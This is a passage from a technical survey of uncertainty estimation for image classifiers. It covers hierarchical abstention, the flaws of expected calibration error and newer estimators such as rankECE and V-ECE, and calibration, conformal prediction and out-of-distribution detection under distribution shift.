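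Their method needs a tree of classes, such as one in which golden retrievers are dogs and dogs are animals. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its classes. The classifier starts at its most likely class and moves up the tree until it reaches a group whose probability meets the cut-off. In one of their examples, a vision transformer wrongly labels a dog as a golden retriever with a confidence of 0.29, but gives a broader, correct label when the cut-off is higher. They apply temperature scaling first because errors in the individual probabilities add up in these sums, which makes calibration matter more here than in ordinary abstention.

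A broad answer is more often right but less useful, and answering "object" for every image would never be wrong. Goren and colleagues therefore measure how much information an answer contains:

information = 1 − log(classes in the group) / log(all classes)

With 1,000 classes, a single class has an information score of 1, a group of ten scores 0.67, a group of 100 scores 0.33 and the whole tree scores 0. One vision transformer had an error rate of 13% when it always named a single class and 4% when its average information score was 0.8. In tests on more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the method outperformed ordinary abstention and improved calibration.

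The formula depends only on the number of classes in a group, which may have little to do with what the user needs. "Malignant" helps a doctor because all three tumours call for urgent action. A group containing a harmless growth and a dangerous one that looks similar could score just as high without helping her decide whether to act urgently. A prediction set doesn't have this problem, because it can list any combination of labels, but a list of thirty dog breeds is harder to use than the word "dog".

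### Mistakes and unknown images together

A classifier in use will mislabel some images and receive others from unknown classes, but most benchmarks test these problems separately. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested them together in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. In their test, the classifier should abstain whenever its label would be wrong, and any label for an image from an unknown class counts as wrong. They compared using one score to decide when to answer with using two, where an image has to pass one cut-off on softmax confidence and another on a score designed to detect images from unknown classes.

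The table shows the area under the risk–coverage curve for a vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy on ImageNet. "Near" unknowns are classes that resemble those in ImageNet, and "far" ones include textures and wildlife photographs from other collections.

| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.226 | 0.077 |

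Softmax confidence was the best single score for near unknowns and nearly the best for far ones. Adding the Mahalanobis distance reduced the area by 21% for far unknowns and by 6% for near ones. Adding most of the other scores helped less.

These figures overstate the benefit of using pairs. For each answer rate, the measure uses the combination of cut-offs that gives the lowest risk on the test images, so a pair can never do worse than softmax confidence alone. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test on CIFAR-100, choosing the cut-offs on one set of unknown images and testing them on another. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 100 (higher is better), softmax confidence scored 24.4, the second score alone 24.9 and the pair 26.0. With the best cut-offs for the test images, the pair would have scored 31.9. Choosing the cut-offs without knowing the unknown test images therefore lowered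 the pair's score by 5.9 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by adding the second score to softmax confidence.

Training also matters, and accuracy alone may not show its effect. When Li and colleagues trained a small residual network on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 77.8%. But with softmax confidence as the only score, the area under the curve also rose, from 0.202 to 0.258 for near unknowns and from 0.368 to 0.427 for far ones. Their own recipe, SURE+, combines other kinds of augmentation and averages the network's weights during training. It raised accuracy to 81.7% and reduced the areas to 0.173 and 0.314.

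All these areas depend on how many unknown images the test contains. The near test on ImageNet had almost 55,000, about as many as the ordinary test images. In a clinic where only one scan in a hundred shows an unknown condition, most of the wrong answers would be ordinary misclassifications, and a second score would add much less.

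## Can calibration be measured well enough to compare models?

Claims about which networks report confidence better rest mostly on expected calibration error (ECE), and many of the reported differences are small. For example, Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks whose ECE differed by only 0.009. Researchers disagree about whether ECE can support such fine comparisons. Computing it requires the network's accuracy at each level of confidence, but a test set shows only whether each answer was right or wrong.

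### Two opposite biases

Binning estimates calibration by pooling images with similar confidence, but it can hide errors. Suppose a bin holds equally many images at confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, and the network is right on 92% of the images at 0.82 and 78% of those at 0.88. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap between them is zero, although every confidence in the bin is off by 0.10.

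Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited test images, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. They showed that for any fixed set of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more realistic test, they corrected a VGG network with Platt scaling on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, chose the bin edges on 5,000 more and measured the error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, and they concluded from finer bins that the true error was at least twice as high.

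Sampling noise, by contrast, raises ECE, and its effect also grows with the number of bins, so it may account for some of that increase. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 10,000 images confidences very close to 0.8, and the images are split into 100 bins of 100. Each bin has 80 correct answers on average, but accuracy varies from bin to bin with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04. The average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so ECE is about 0.032 even though the true calibration error is zero. With 15 bins of about 667 images, ECE is about 0.012.

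Noise distorts the ECE most for the best-calibrated classifiers. If the true gap were 0.05 in every bin, the ECE with 100 bins would average 0.054, only slightly too high. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, it would average 0.032. The measured difference between the two would therefore be 0.022, less than half the true difference of 0.05.

One can estimate this noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that squares the gap in each bin and then subtracts

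accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / (images in the bin − 1)

In the example with 100 bins, the squared gap and the correction both average 0.0016, so their difference averages zero. The correction doesn't address errors that cancel within a bin. To prevent those, Kumar and colleagues propose changing the classifier's output. They fit a recalibration function such as Platt scaling, sort the resulting probabilities into equally filled bins, and replace each probability with its bin's average. Every image in a bin then has the same confidence, so errors at different confidences can no longer cancel. The classifier loses some of its ability to rank images, but the loss is small with many bins.

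### When the number of bins decides the result

Minderer and colleagues showed that the number of bins used to compute ECE can determine whether more accurate models appear better or worse calibrated. They took BiT networks that differed in size, pretraining data and length of pretraining, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and applied temperature scaling. ECE then changed almost linearly with the error rate, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins.

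The reason is that the noise depends on accuracy. For the squared gap in one bin, they derive

upward bias = [Var(A) + Var(C) − 2 Cov(A, C)] / n

where n is the number of images in the bin, A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. In a narrow bin the confidence hardly varies, so the main term is Var(A), which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). It is 0.25 at an accuracy of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.95. The table shows the resulting ECE for perfectly calibrated classifiers on 10,000 images.

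| Equally filled bins | All confidences near 0.95 | Near 0.8 | Near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.040 |

Adding bins therefore raises ECE most for less accurate networks, which makes accurate networks look better calibrated. The covariance term strengthens this effect because the confidence of more accurate networks is also more closely related to whether their answers are right.

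Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 photographs into 100 equally filled bins. With those bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences were all near 0.8 would have an ECE of about 0.016 from noise alone, not far below the 0.0185 they measured for a 50-layer residual network. Real networks give many images a confidence near 1, where there is less noise, so noise probably explains less of the 0.0185 than this example suggests. But it could easily affect a difference of 0.009 between two networks with very different accuracy.

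### Other choices that change the ranking

The position of the bin edges also matters. Networks classify most images with high confidence, so if the bins have equal width, one or two of them often determine most of the result. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* recommends bins that each hold the same number of images, which gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods as the number of bins changed.

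A ranking can also depend on whether one pools the classes. The same study compared ordinary histogram binning on ImageNet with a version fitted separately for each class. It evaluated both with ECE and with the average of the ECEs computed for each class.

| Measure | No correction | Histogram binning | Histogram binning per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-by-class ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

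The per-class correction scores worse than no correction on ECE, but best of the three on the class-by-class measure. On each measure, the best-scoring correction is the one built on the same principle as the measure. The class-by-class values must also be very noisy, since ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs include only 50 of each class, and those 50 are divided among several bins.

Measuring calibration for all classes, not just the top one, can also change the result. Kumar and colleagues cite two studies in which temperature scaling gave better top-label calibration than vector scaling but worse calibration across all classes. The same name can also refer to different measures. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), "static calibration error" originally meant an average over separate classes, but the widely used code for it pools the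 classes.

Researchers must also choose between absolute and squared gaps. Suppose one classifier's confidence is off by 0.03 on every image, and another's is off by 0.10 on a fifth of the images and exact on the rest. The average absolute gaps are 0.03 and 0.02, so the second classifier looks better. The root mean squared gaps are 0.03 and 0.045, so the first looks better. Neither choice is wrong, but a clinic that worries about large errors should prefer squared gaps.

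*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* tested the combined effect of such choices by ranking ten networks of the same design with many versions of the measure. A rank correlation of 1 between two versions means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones. The average correlations were between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, and between 0.11 and 0.35 on handwritten digits. This is a hard test because networks of the same design may differ little in calibration, but many published comparisons involve similarly small differences.

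### Why every estimate needs an assumption

More images and better bins cannot remove the problem entirely. Suppose a network gives thousands of images slightly different confidences, all near 0.8. It may have an 80% chance of being right on each image, in which case it is calibrated. Or it may always be right at 80% of those confidence values and always wrong at the other 20%, in no visible pattern, so that 0.80013 always goes with a right answer and 0.80014 with a wrong one. If no two test images have exactly the same confidence, both networks get about 80% of the answers right, in random order. Yet the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at that confidence is 0 for the calibrated network and 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for the erratic one. Since the test results look the same, any estimate based on them must be wrong by at least 0.08 for one of the networks.

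Chatterjee and Barber (2026) give the general result in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. If a classifier's probabilities can take any value in an interval around c, then whatever the estimation method and however many test images it uses, its average estimate of the squared error can be off by c(1 − c)/2 for some population of images. At c = 0.8 this is 0.08, as in the example.

A real classifier is unlikely to behave like the erratic network, since its accuracy presumably changes gradually with its confidence. The result therefore doesn't make published ECE values worthless, but it does mean that they all rely on an assumption of this kind, which, as Kumar and colleagues point out, nobody can verify in practice.

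### Distance from calibration

One response is to use a different measure, such as the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023. It is the smallest average change to a classifier's probabilities that would make it perfectly calibrated.

Suppose half the photographs show dogs and half show wolves, and a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.501 for every dog and 0.499 for every wolf. The ECE of the "dog" probability is 0.499, since photographs at 0.501 always show dogs and those at 0.499 never do. Moving every probability by 0.001, to 0.5, would make the classifier perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. The same small change would lower the ECE to 0, which shows how unstable ECE can be. The erratic network above also has a distance close to zero, because setting all its confidences to 0.8 would calibrate it. An estimator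 of the distance therefore doesn't need to distinguish it from the calibrated network.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes smooth ECE, a practical relative of this distance. For each image, smooth ECE subtracts the confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and spreads the difference over nearby confidence values with a bell-shaped curve. It then adds up the curves, and the error is the average absolute value of the sum. The width of the curve is set equal to this error, so the user has no bin count to choose.

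Because of this stability, the distance can be small even when the classifier's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. In this example, the classifier separates dogs and wolves perfectly, but someone who sees "0.501" beside a photograph will think it is guessing. ECE reflects this discrepancy, but the distance hardly does. A small distance shows only that a small change would calibrate the classifier.

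### Comparing neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber keep the squared version of ECE as their target but replace the bins with pairs of neighbouring images. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the test images by confidence and computes the outcome minus the confidence for each. It then multiplies each difference by that of the next image in the list, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1/n) Σ (outcome_i − confidence_i) × (outcome_{i+1} − confidence_{i+1})

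Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.8 but is right only 70% of the time. The outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence is 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one, which averages −0.10. The outcomes for two neighbouring images are independent, so the product of their differences averages (−0.10)², or 0.01, which is the squared calibration error. Squaring each image's own difference would instead give an average of 0.22, mostly because of chance. For a calibrated classifier, the products average zero, so noise adds no upward bias.

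On average, rankECE never exceeds the true squared error. The shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the calibration gap rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The assumption of gradual change is needed to keep this bound small, because V is enormous for the erratic network.

Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on simulated predictions with known true error. The gap between confidence and accuracy changed smoothly in one simulation, and in others it had narrow spikes or oscillated ever faster. The average rankECE soon came close to the true error in all of them. Binned estimates were less accurate. With ten bins, they missed much of the error when the gap oscillated, and with one bin for every 20 images, they persistently overestimated it. Chatterjee and Barber found similar results for four sentiment classifiers on product reviews. The true error was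 unknown there, so they substituted a noise-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews.

These results are averages over 100 repetitions, whereas a user usually has one test set. For a calibrated classifier and 10,000 images with confidence near 0.8, the theory behind rankECE gives it a standard deviation of 0.16/√10,000, or 0.0016. A classifier whose confidence is off by 0.03 everywhere has a squared error of 0.0009, so rankECE could easily miss it. A 15-bin estimate with the noise correction would have a standard deviation of about 0.0001 and would detect the error. RankECE is better for irregular errors that bins would hide, but a few bins use the data more efficiently when the problem is the general overconfidence common in image networks.

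### Measuring what recalibration would gain

Berta and colleagues, four of whom also built CalArena, start from the idea that a classifier's calibration error is the amount by which the best possible recalibration would improve it. Their estimator, V-ECE, works as follows:

1. Divide the test images into five parts and fit a recalibration method on four of them. The default applies temperature scaling and then refines it with a set of small decision trees.
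2. On the remaining part, note whether the fitted method would raise or lower each confidence.
3. If it would lower the confidence, record the confidence minus the outcome. If it would raise it, record the outcome minus the confidence.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts, average all the values, and replace a negative average with zero.

Suppose the classifier again reports 0.8 and is right 70% of the time, and the recalibration method lowers the confidence to 0.74. Right answers contribute −0.2 and wrong ones 0.8, which averages to 0.10, the exact error. The estimate is exact because the method moved the confidence in the right direction, even though it didn't reach the right probability of 0.70. If it had raised the confidence instead, the average would be −0.10, so mistakes in the fitting lower the estimate. For squared error, the estimate is the Brier score before recalibration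 minus the score after it. This gives 0.0084 instead of the true 0.01, because the size of the correction matters too.

V-ECE is therefore either correct on average or too low, apart from the effect of replacing negative values with zero. Berta and colleagues show that no estimator can be exactly right on average, even for a classifier that always reports 0.5. If the true frequency is θ, the error is |θ − 0.5|, which has a corner at θ = 0.5. The average of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ, so it has no corner and cannot equal the error for every θ.

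One test of V-ECE used 344 classifiers of tabular data from CalArena. For each classifier, a separate model learned to predict the outcome from the classifier's probabilities. New labels were then drawn at random from that model's predictions, so the true calibration error for these labels was known exactly. On two-class tasks, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the absolute error, while ordinary ECE with 15 equal-width bins typically overestimated it by about a third. With more than two classes, V-ECE recovered about 70% of the error over the whole probability vector, while the only earlier method in the comparison typically gave more than twice the true value.

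Squared errors were much harder to recover, and V-ECE typically found less than half of them. According to the paper's text, V-ECE beats the noise-corrected binned estimate on two-class tasks, but the detailed results show no significant difference.

The most accurate estimate did not always rank classifiers best. When Berta and colleagues ranked the eight classifiers for each two-class dataset by absolute error, ordinary ECE ordered about 85% of pairs correctly and V-ECE about 78%. ECE can overestimate the error and still rank well, because an overestimate shared by all the classifiers does not change their order. V-ECE gave the best rankings on tasks with more than two classes. These results do not show that ECE ranks image networks well, because the benchmark contained no images, and Minderer and colleagues showed that networks with very different accuracy do not share the same overestimate.

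### Comparing models by proper scores instead

The proposal by Ferrer and Ramos to compare systems only by proper scoring rules would avoid this difficulty. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are simple averages over the test images, so they need no bins and have no upward bias from noise. But they mix calibration with accuracy and ranking, since every proper score, like the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

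expected score = calibration error + refinement

Let q be a list of predicted probabilities and r the true class frequencies among images that receive this list. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) gives the calibration term for the two usual scores, and the refinement term is the score one would get by reporting r itself:

| Score | Calibration error, averaged over images | Refinement, averaged over images |
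|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Σ (r_k − q_k)² | Σ r_k (1 − r_k) |
| NLL | Σ r_k log(r_k / q_k) | −Σ r_k log r_k |

*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber, 2024) extends this decomposition to other kinds of prediction and uses it to define a "proper calibration error".

Suppose a two-class network reports 0.80 confidence on every image and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, so its NLL of 0.500 comes entirely from refinement. A second network reports 0.95 on every image but is right 85% of the time. Its NLL is 0.493, of which 0.070 is calibration error and 0.423 is refinement. The overconfident network has the lower, and therefore better, NLL because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs its ten-point error in confidence.

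That order is right for someone choosing a network to recalibrate, since recalibration could remove the 0.070. Finding out which network's confidence is more trustworthy requires separating the two terms. To do that, one has to estimate r, which is the same problem that makes ECE unreliable. Comparisons between corrections of the same classifier, such as CalArena's, can skip this step.

### Which rankings survive a change of measure

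Noise should not obscure large differences in ECE, such as the gap of almost 12 points that Guo and colleagues found between LeNet-5 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. With their 15 bins and 10,000 test images, noise adds at most about 1.5 points. Temperature scaling just as clearly improves ResNet-110's calibration, but noise alone could produce the remaining 1.26%, and binning could also hide some error. On CIFAR-10, the ECE values of 0.83% for temperature scaling and 0.88% for vector scaling are too close to rank one method above the other.

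Minderer and colleagues checked their conclusions using NLL, the Brier score and other versions of ECE. The order of individual models sometimes changed, but the relations between families stayed largely the same. The largest vision transformers and MLP-Mixers mostly remained Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated. The most accurate model is Pareto-optimal however poor its calibration, so this is weaker support than it seems. They also predicted each model's NLL and Brier score from its error rate and examined the residuals, which is a better test, but the residuals can reflect both calibration and how well a model ranks its answers.

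Their finding that larger models within a family are slightly worse calibrated is less certain, because it depends on small differences in ECE between models of different accuracy, and changing the number of bins can reverse the relation. The same caution applies to the newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested. Before temperature scaling, ConvNeXt's ECE was more than twice that of the older vision transformer, and this difference is probably real. After scaling, their ECEs differed by only 0.005, and a different set of bins could reverse their order.

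## Do uncertainty estimates hold when the images change?

Most of the results so far come from test images that share a source with the training images. A classifier in use will also receive images from other cameras and places, and sometimes images of objects for which it has no class. Confidence scores matter most on these images because the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

### Certainty far from the training images

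The networks that Grefsrud and colleagues tested made predictions with almost full confidence for points far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) had already proved that nearly every ReLU network does this.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Suppose one multiplies all the values of an input x by a growing number α. The input then moves along a straight line. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the line can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. There the logit of class k is

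logit_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest v_k · x leads every other class by an amount that grows with α, so its confidence tends to 1. The proof fails only if two classes have identical v_k or if x happens to produce an exact tie.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a fixed number doesn't stop the largest one's lead from growing without limit. An older design, the radial basis function network, avoids it by computing logits from an input's closeness to the training points, so an input far from all of them gets a probability close to 1/K for each of the K classes.

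Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tried the same construction on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They scaled up images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, and the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images.

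They also trained a second network to give low confidence on noise. Half of its training images were noise. For each noise image, they searched for a similar image on which the network had high confidence, then trained the network to lower that confidence. The table shows the average confidence of both networks.

| Images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
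| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The extra training lowered confidence on noise to 0.1, the minimum possible with ten classes, without increasing the test error. It also helped with house numbers, but made no difference for CIFAR-100 or photographs of classrooms, which are structured more like the CIFAR-10 images. Training a network to give low confidence on one kind of unfamiliar image may not lower its confidence on other kinds.

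### Corrupted photographs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They tested a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, corrupting the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the median expected calibration error (ECE) over all the corrupted test sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceeded.

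| Method | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Calibration worsened with stronger corruption whatever the method. Deep ensembles held up best overall, and their advantage was largest on the badly damaged images.

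A temperature fitted to clear images can fail on blurred ones. Suppose a two-class network separates its logits by 4 on clear images and is right on 88% of them. A temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence of 0.88. On blurred images, the separation falls to 3 and the accuracy to 60%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.82, which is 22 points too high. Correcting this would take a temperature of about 7.4, but that would lower the confidence on clear images to 0.63, well below their 88% accuracy.

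Ensembles have an advantage here because separately trained networks often react differently to the same corruption, and averaging their conflicting predictions lowers the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single CIFAR-10 network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption. This partly answers the objection that a developer could use an ensemble's computation for one larger network instead, although the wider network was still much smaller than an ensemble of ten. Five networks were enough to get most of the ensemble's benefit.

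### Larger and newer networks

Minderer and colleagues repeated the corruption test on their much larger set of models. Calibration again worsened with stronger corruption, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for the other families. In most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated than the smaller ones on clean photographs but usually better calibrated under strong corruption.

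Minderer and colleagues also found that the best-calibrated model families on ImageNet remained among the best on new photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on photographs chosen for their difficulty. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on ordinary test images does not usually carry over to shifted ones. The two findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods applied to the same architecture, while Minderer and colleagues compared architectures. A method such as temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence on clean images without changing how the network responds to blur.

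Accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on the shifted images, partly because of how ECE is computed. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Suppose corruption lowers the average confidence of two such networks by 5 points, but lowers the accuracy of one by 20 points and of the other by 8. Their ECEs rise by 0.15 and 0.03. A network's ECE therefore rises less when it keeps more of its accuracy, even if its confidence responds no better to the corruption.

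Hekler and colleagues found that ECE instead fell as corruption increased in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, the newer models that were underconfident on clean photographs. ConvNeXt's average confidence on clean images was about nine points below its accuracy. If blur lowered accuracy by 12 points and confidence by 6, the gap would shrink to three points, even though the network would make many more mistakes.

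On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones. The newer models also did better on ImageNet-A, but that comparison is less fair because ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, and one of the older models was a ResNet-50.

Recalibration could undo this advantage. Temperature scaling worsened EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. This is probably because the temperature was fitted to clean photographs, where EVA was underconfident, so it also raised EVA's confidence on corrupted photographs, which needed no increase. Recalibration also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

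So part of the newer models' apparent robustness comes from two errors that cancel, but not all of it. Their confidence also moved less towards overconfidence than the older models' did, and they still had lower ECE under severe shift after recalibration. However, the pattern disappeared in ConvNeXt and BEiT after fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, where corruption made their calibration worse.

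### Other hospitals, scanners and places

Blurring a photograph is easy, but it may be a poor stand-in for the changes a classifier meets in use. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested their 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts:

| Task | Images for training | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density | Mammograms from one type of scanner | Other scanners and image types |
| Disease on chest X-rays | One collection (CheXpert) | Another collection (MIMIC-CXR) |
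| Diabetic eye disease | One collection of retinal photographs | Two collections from other countries |
| Tissue samples | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Wild animals | Some locations | Other locations |
| 345 kinds of object | Photographs | Clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings and sketches |
| 17 and 30 broad classes (two tasks) | Some subgroups of each class | Other subgroups |

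Fine-tuned encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP stayed better calibrated than the six architectures trained from scratch when the images changed, whichever correction the researchers applied. To check whether model size explained the difference, the researchers compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained from scratch and one that started from DINOv2. The one that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated.

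Among the models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size. Minderer and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on corrupted images, but most of their models had been pretrained on very large datasets. Size may therefore help only with enough pretraining.

For single networks, the most effective correction used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out images and gave each texture an equal target probability for every class. They then fitted the temperature as usual. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones.

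Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 scans, and a two-class network's logits differ by 4 on all of them and its prediction is right on 880. Ordinary temperature scaling gives a confidence of 0.88. If we add 100 textures with the same logit difference and a target of one half, the best confidence falls to (880 + 50)/1,100, or about 0.85, which is three points too low for familiar scans. At a hospital where the network is right on only 80% of scans, however, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from eight points to five.

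In this example the textures lower the network's confidence on every image without helping it recognise unfamiliar scans. This would explain why Roschewitz and colleagues found that, on five of the eight tasks, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on familiar images. Training with both label smoothing and an entropy penalty had a similar effect. Without any later correction, it gave the lowest ECE of all the training methods on seven tasks, but often did worse on familiar images.

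Averaging three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images. It was better for shifted images to fit a temperature to each network before averaging, and usually better for familiar ones to fit it afterwards. Adding textures often made ensembles worse, perhaps because averaging had already lowered their confidence enough. The best results overall came from fine-tuning released encoders, fitting an ordinary temperature to each and averaging them. (A more elaborate method that adjusts the temperature by an image's distance from familiar ones helped on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue samples, and changed little on many other tasks.)

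### Prediction sets after a shift

The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction holds only if new images are exchangeable with the held-out ones. If the new images are harder to classify, their true labels get high nonconformity scores more often, so more of those labels fall outside the prediction sets.

Suppose 90% of a hospital's held-out scans come from an old scanner and 10% from a new one. At the chosen threshold, the prediction sets contain the true label for 95% of the old scanner's images and 45% of the new scanner's. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90%. If the hospital later uses both scanners equally, coverage falls to 70%, even though the classifier and the kind of images each scanner produces have not changed.

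Reweighting can repair this. Each held-out image gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of such images in use) / (frequency among the held-out images)

which is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for the old scanner and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for the new one. The threshold becomes the lowest score t for which

(total weight of held-out images with scores up to t) / (total weight of all held-out images + weight of the new image) ≥ 0.9

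With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold. Here the new scanner's images get more weight, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow until coverage returns to 90%.

The method needs three things. First, the relation between images and labels must stay the same, so that a scan with a given appearance is as likely to show disease as before. Second, every kind of image seen in use must have had some chance of appearing in the held-out set. If the new scanner had been absent from that set, its images would have infinite weight, and the only safe prediction set would list every label. Third, the developer must know the weights. They can be estimated from unlabelled images by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, but estimation errors affect the coverage.

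Unequal weights also make the threshold less precise. In the example, 1,000 held-out scans give a threshold about as precise as 360 equally weighted ones would. If only the frequency of each disease changes, and not how it looks, the developer can weight the images by class instead. The chest X-rays and retinal photographs in Roschewitz and colleagues' study differed in scanner, population and disease frequency, so neither kind of weighting would be exactly right.

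### Recognising images that do not belong

Another approach is to detect unfamiliar images and reject them. A detector computes a score for each image and compares it with a cut-off. The simplest score is the softmax confidence. A popular alternative, the energy score, also depends on the overall size of the logits:

energy = −log Σ e^logit

An image with logits of 4, 2 and 0 has an energy of −4.1, and one with logits of 1, −1 and −3 has an energy of −1.1. Softmax gives both images the same probabilities because it depends only on the differences between logits. The second image counts as less familiar under the energy score because its energy is higher. Other detectors use the network's features (Mahalanobis distance), gradients computed for the image (GradNorm), or features combined with logits (ViM).

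A common test sets the cut-off so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. With softmax confidence as the score, Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 78% of the house numbers, 72% of the CIFAR-100 images and 67% of the classrooms. After training with noise, it accepted 12% of the house numbers, but still accepted 71% of the CIFAR-100 images and 68% of the classrooms. Newer scores do better on some tests, but no method in the OpenOOD benchmark leads on every measure, as Li and colleagues point out.

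A network can get better at detecting unfamiliar images without getting better at flagging its mistakes. CutMix worsened a small residual network's results in the joint test by Li and colleagues, even though it made the network better at telling handwritten digits from CIFAR-100 images, the kind it was trained on. The results worsened because the network's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well on CIFAR-100.

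Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors don't measure whether an image is out of distribution. Some measure the classifier's uncertainty, and others measure the distance between features. An ambiguous photograph of a dog at dusk belongs to a known class but gets a low confidence. A fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and wolves may have features close to those of the dogs. If the dog and the fox receive the same score, no cut-off on that score can separate them. They also argue that larger models, more data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on outliers don't fix this mismatch, and that generative models, which learn what familiar images look like, have other limitations.

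How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If a clinic wants to know that its scanner has changed, a detector that mostly flags ambiguous scans will mislead it. Rejecting ambiguous images is reasonable if the aim is to avoid wrong labels, because their labels may well be wrong. An image from an unknown class is always misclassified, since every available label is wrong, but a classifier may still label scans from a new scanner correctly. A detector that perfectly separated new-scanner images from familiar ones would reject all the new scans even if the classifier labelled 95% of them correctly, and it would accept every familiar scan that the classifier got wrong.

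### What no method can promise

Suppose a classifier labels certain scans "malignant", and two new hospitals produce exactly the same mixture of scans. At one hospital, 90% of the scans with this label are malignant. At the other, where a harmless condition that looks the same is more common, only 60% are. A method that uses only the scans must report the same confidence at both. A confidence of 0.75 is off by 15 percentage points at each hospital, and any other value is off by more at one of them.

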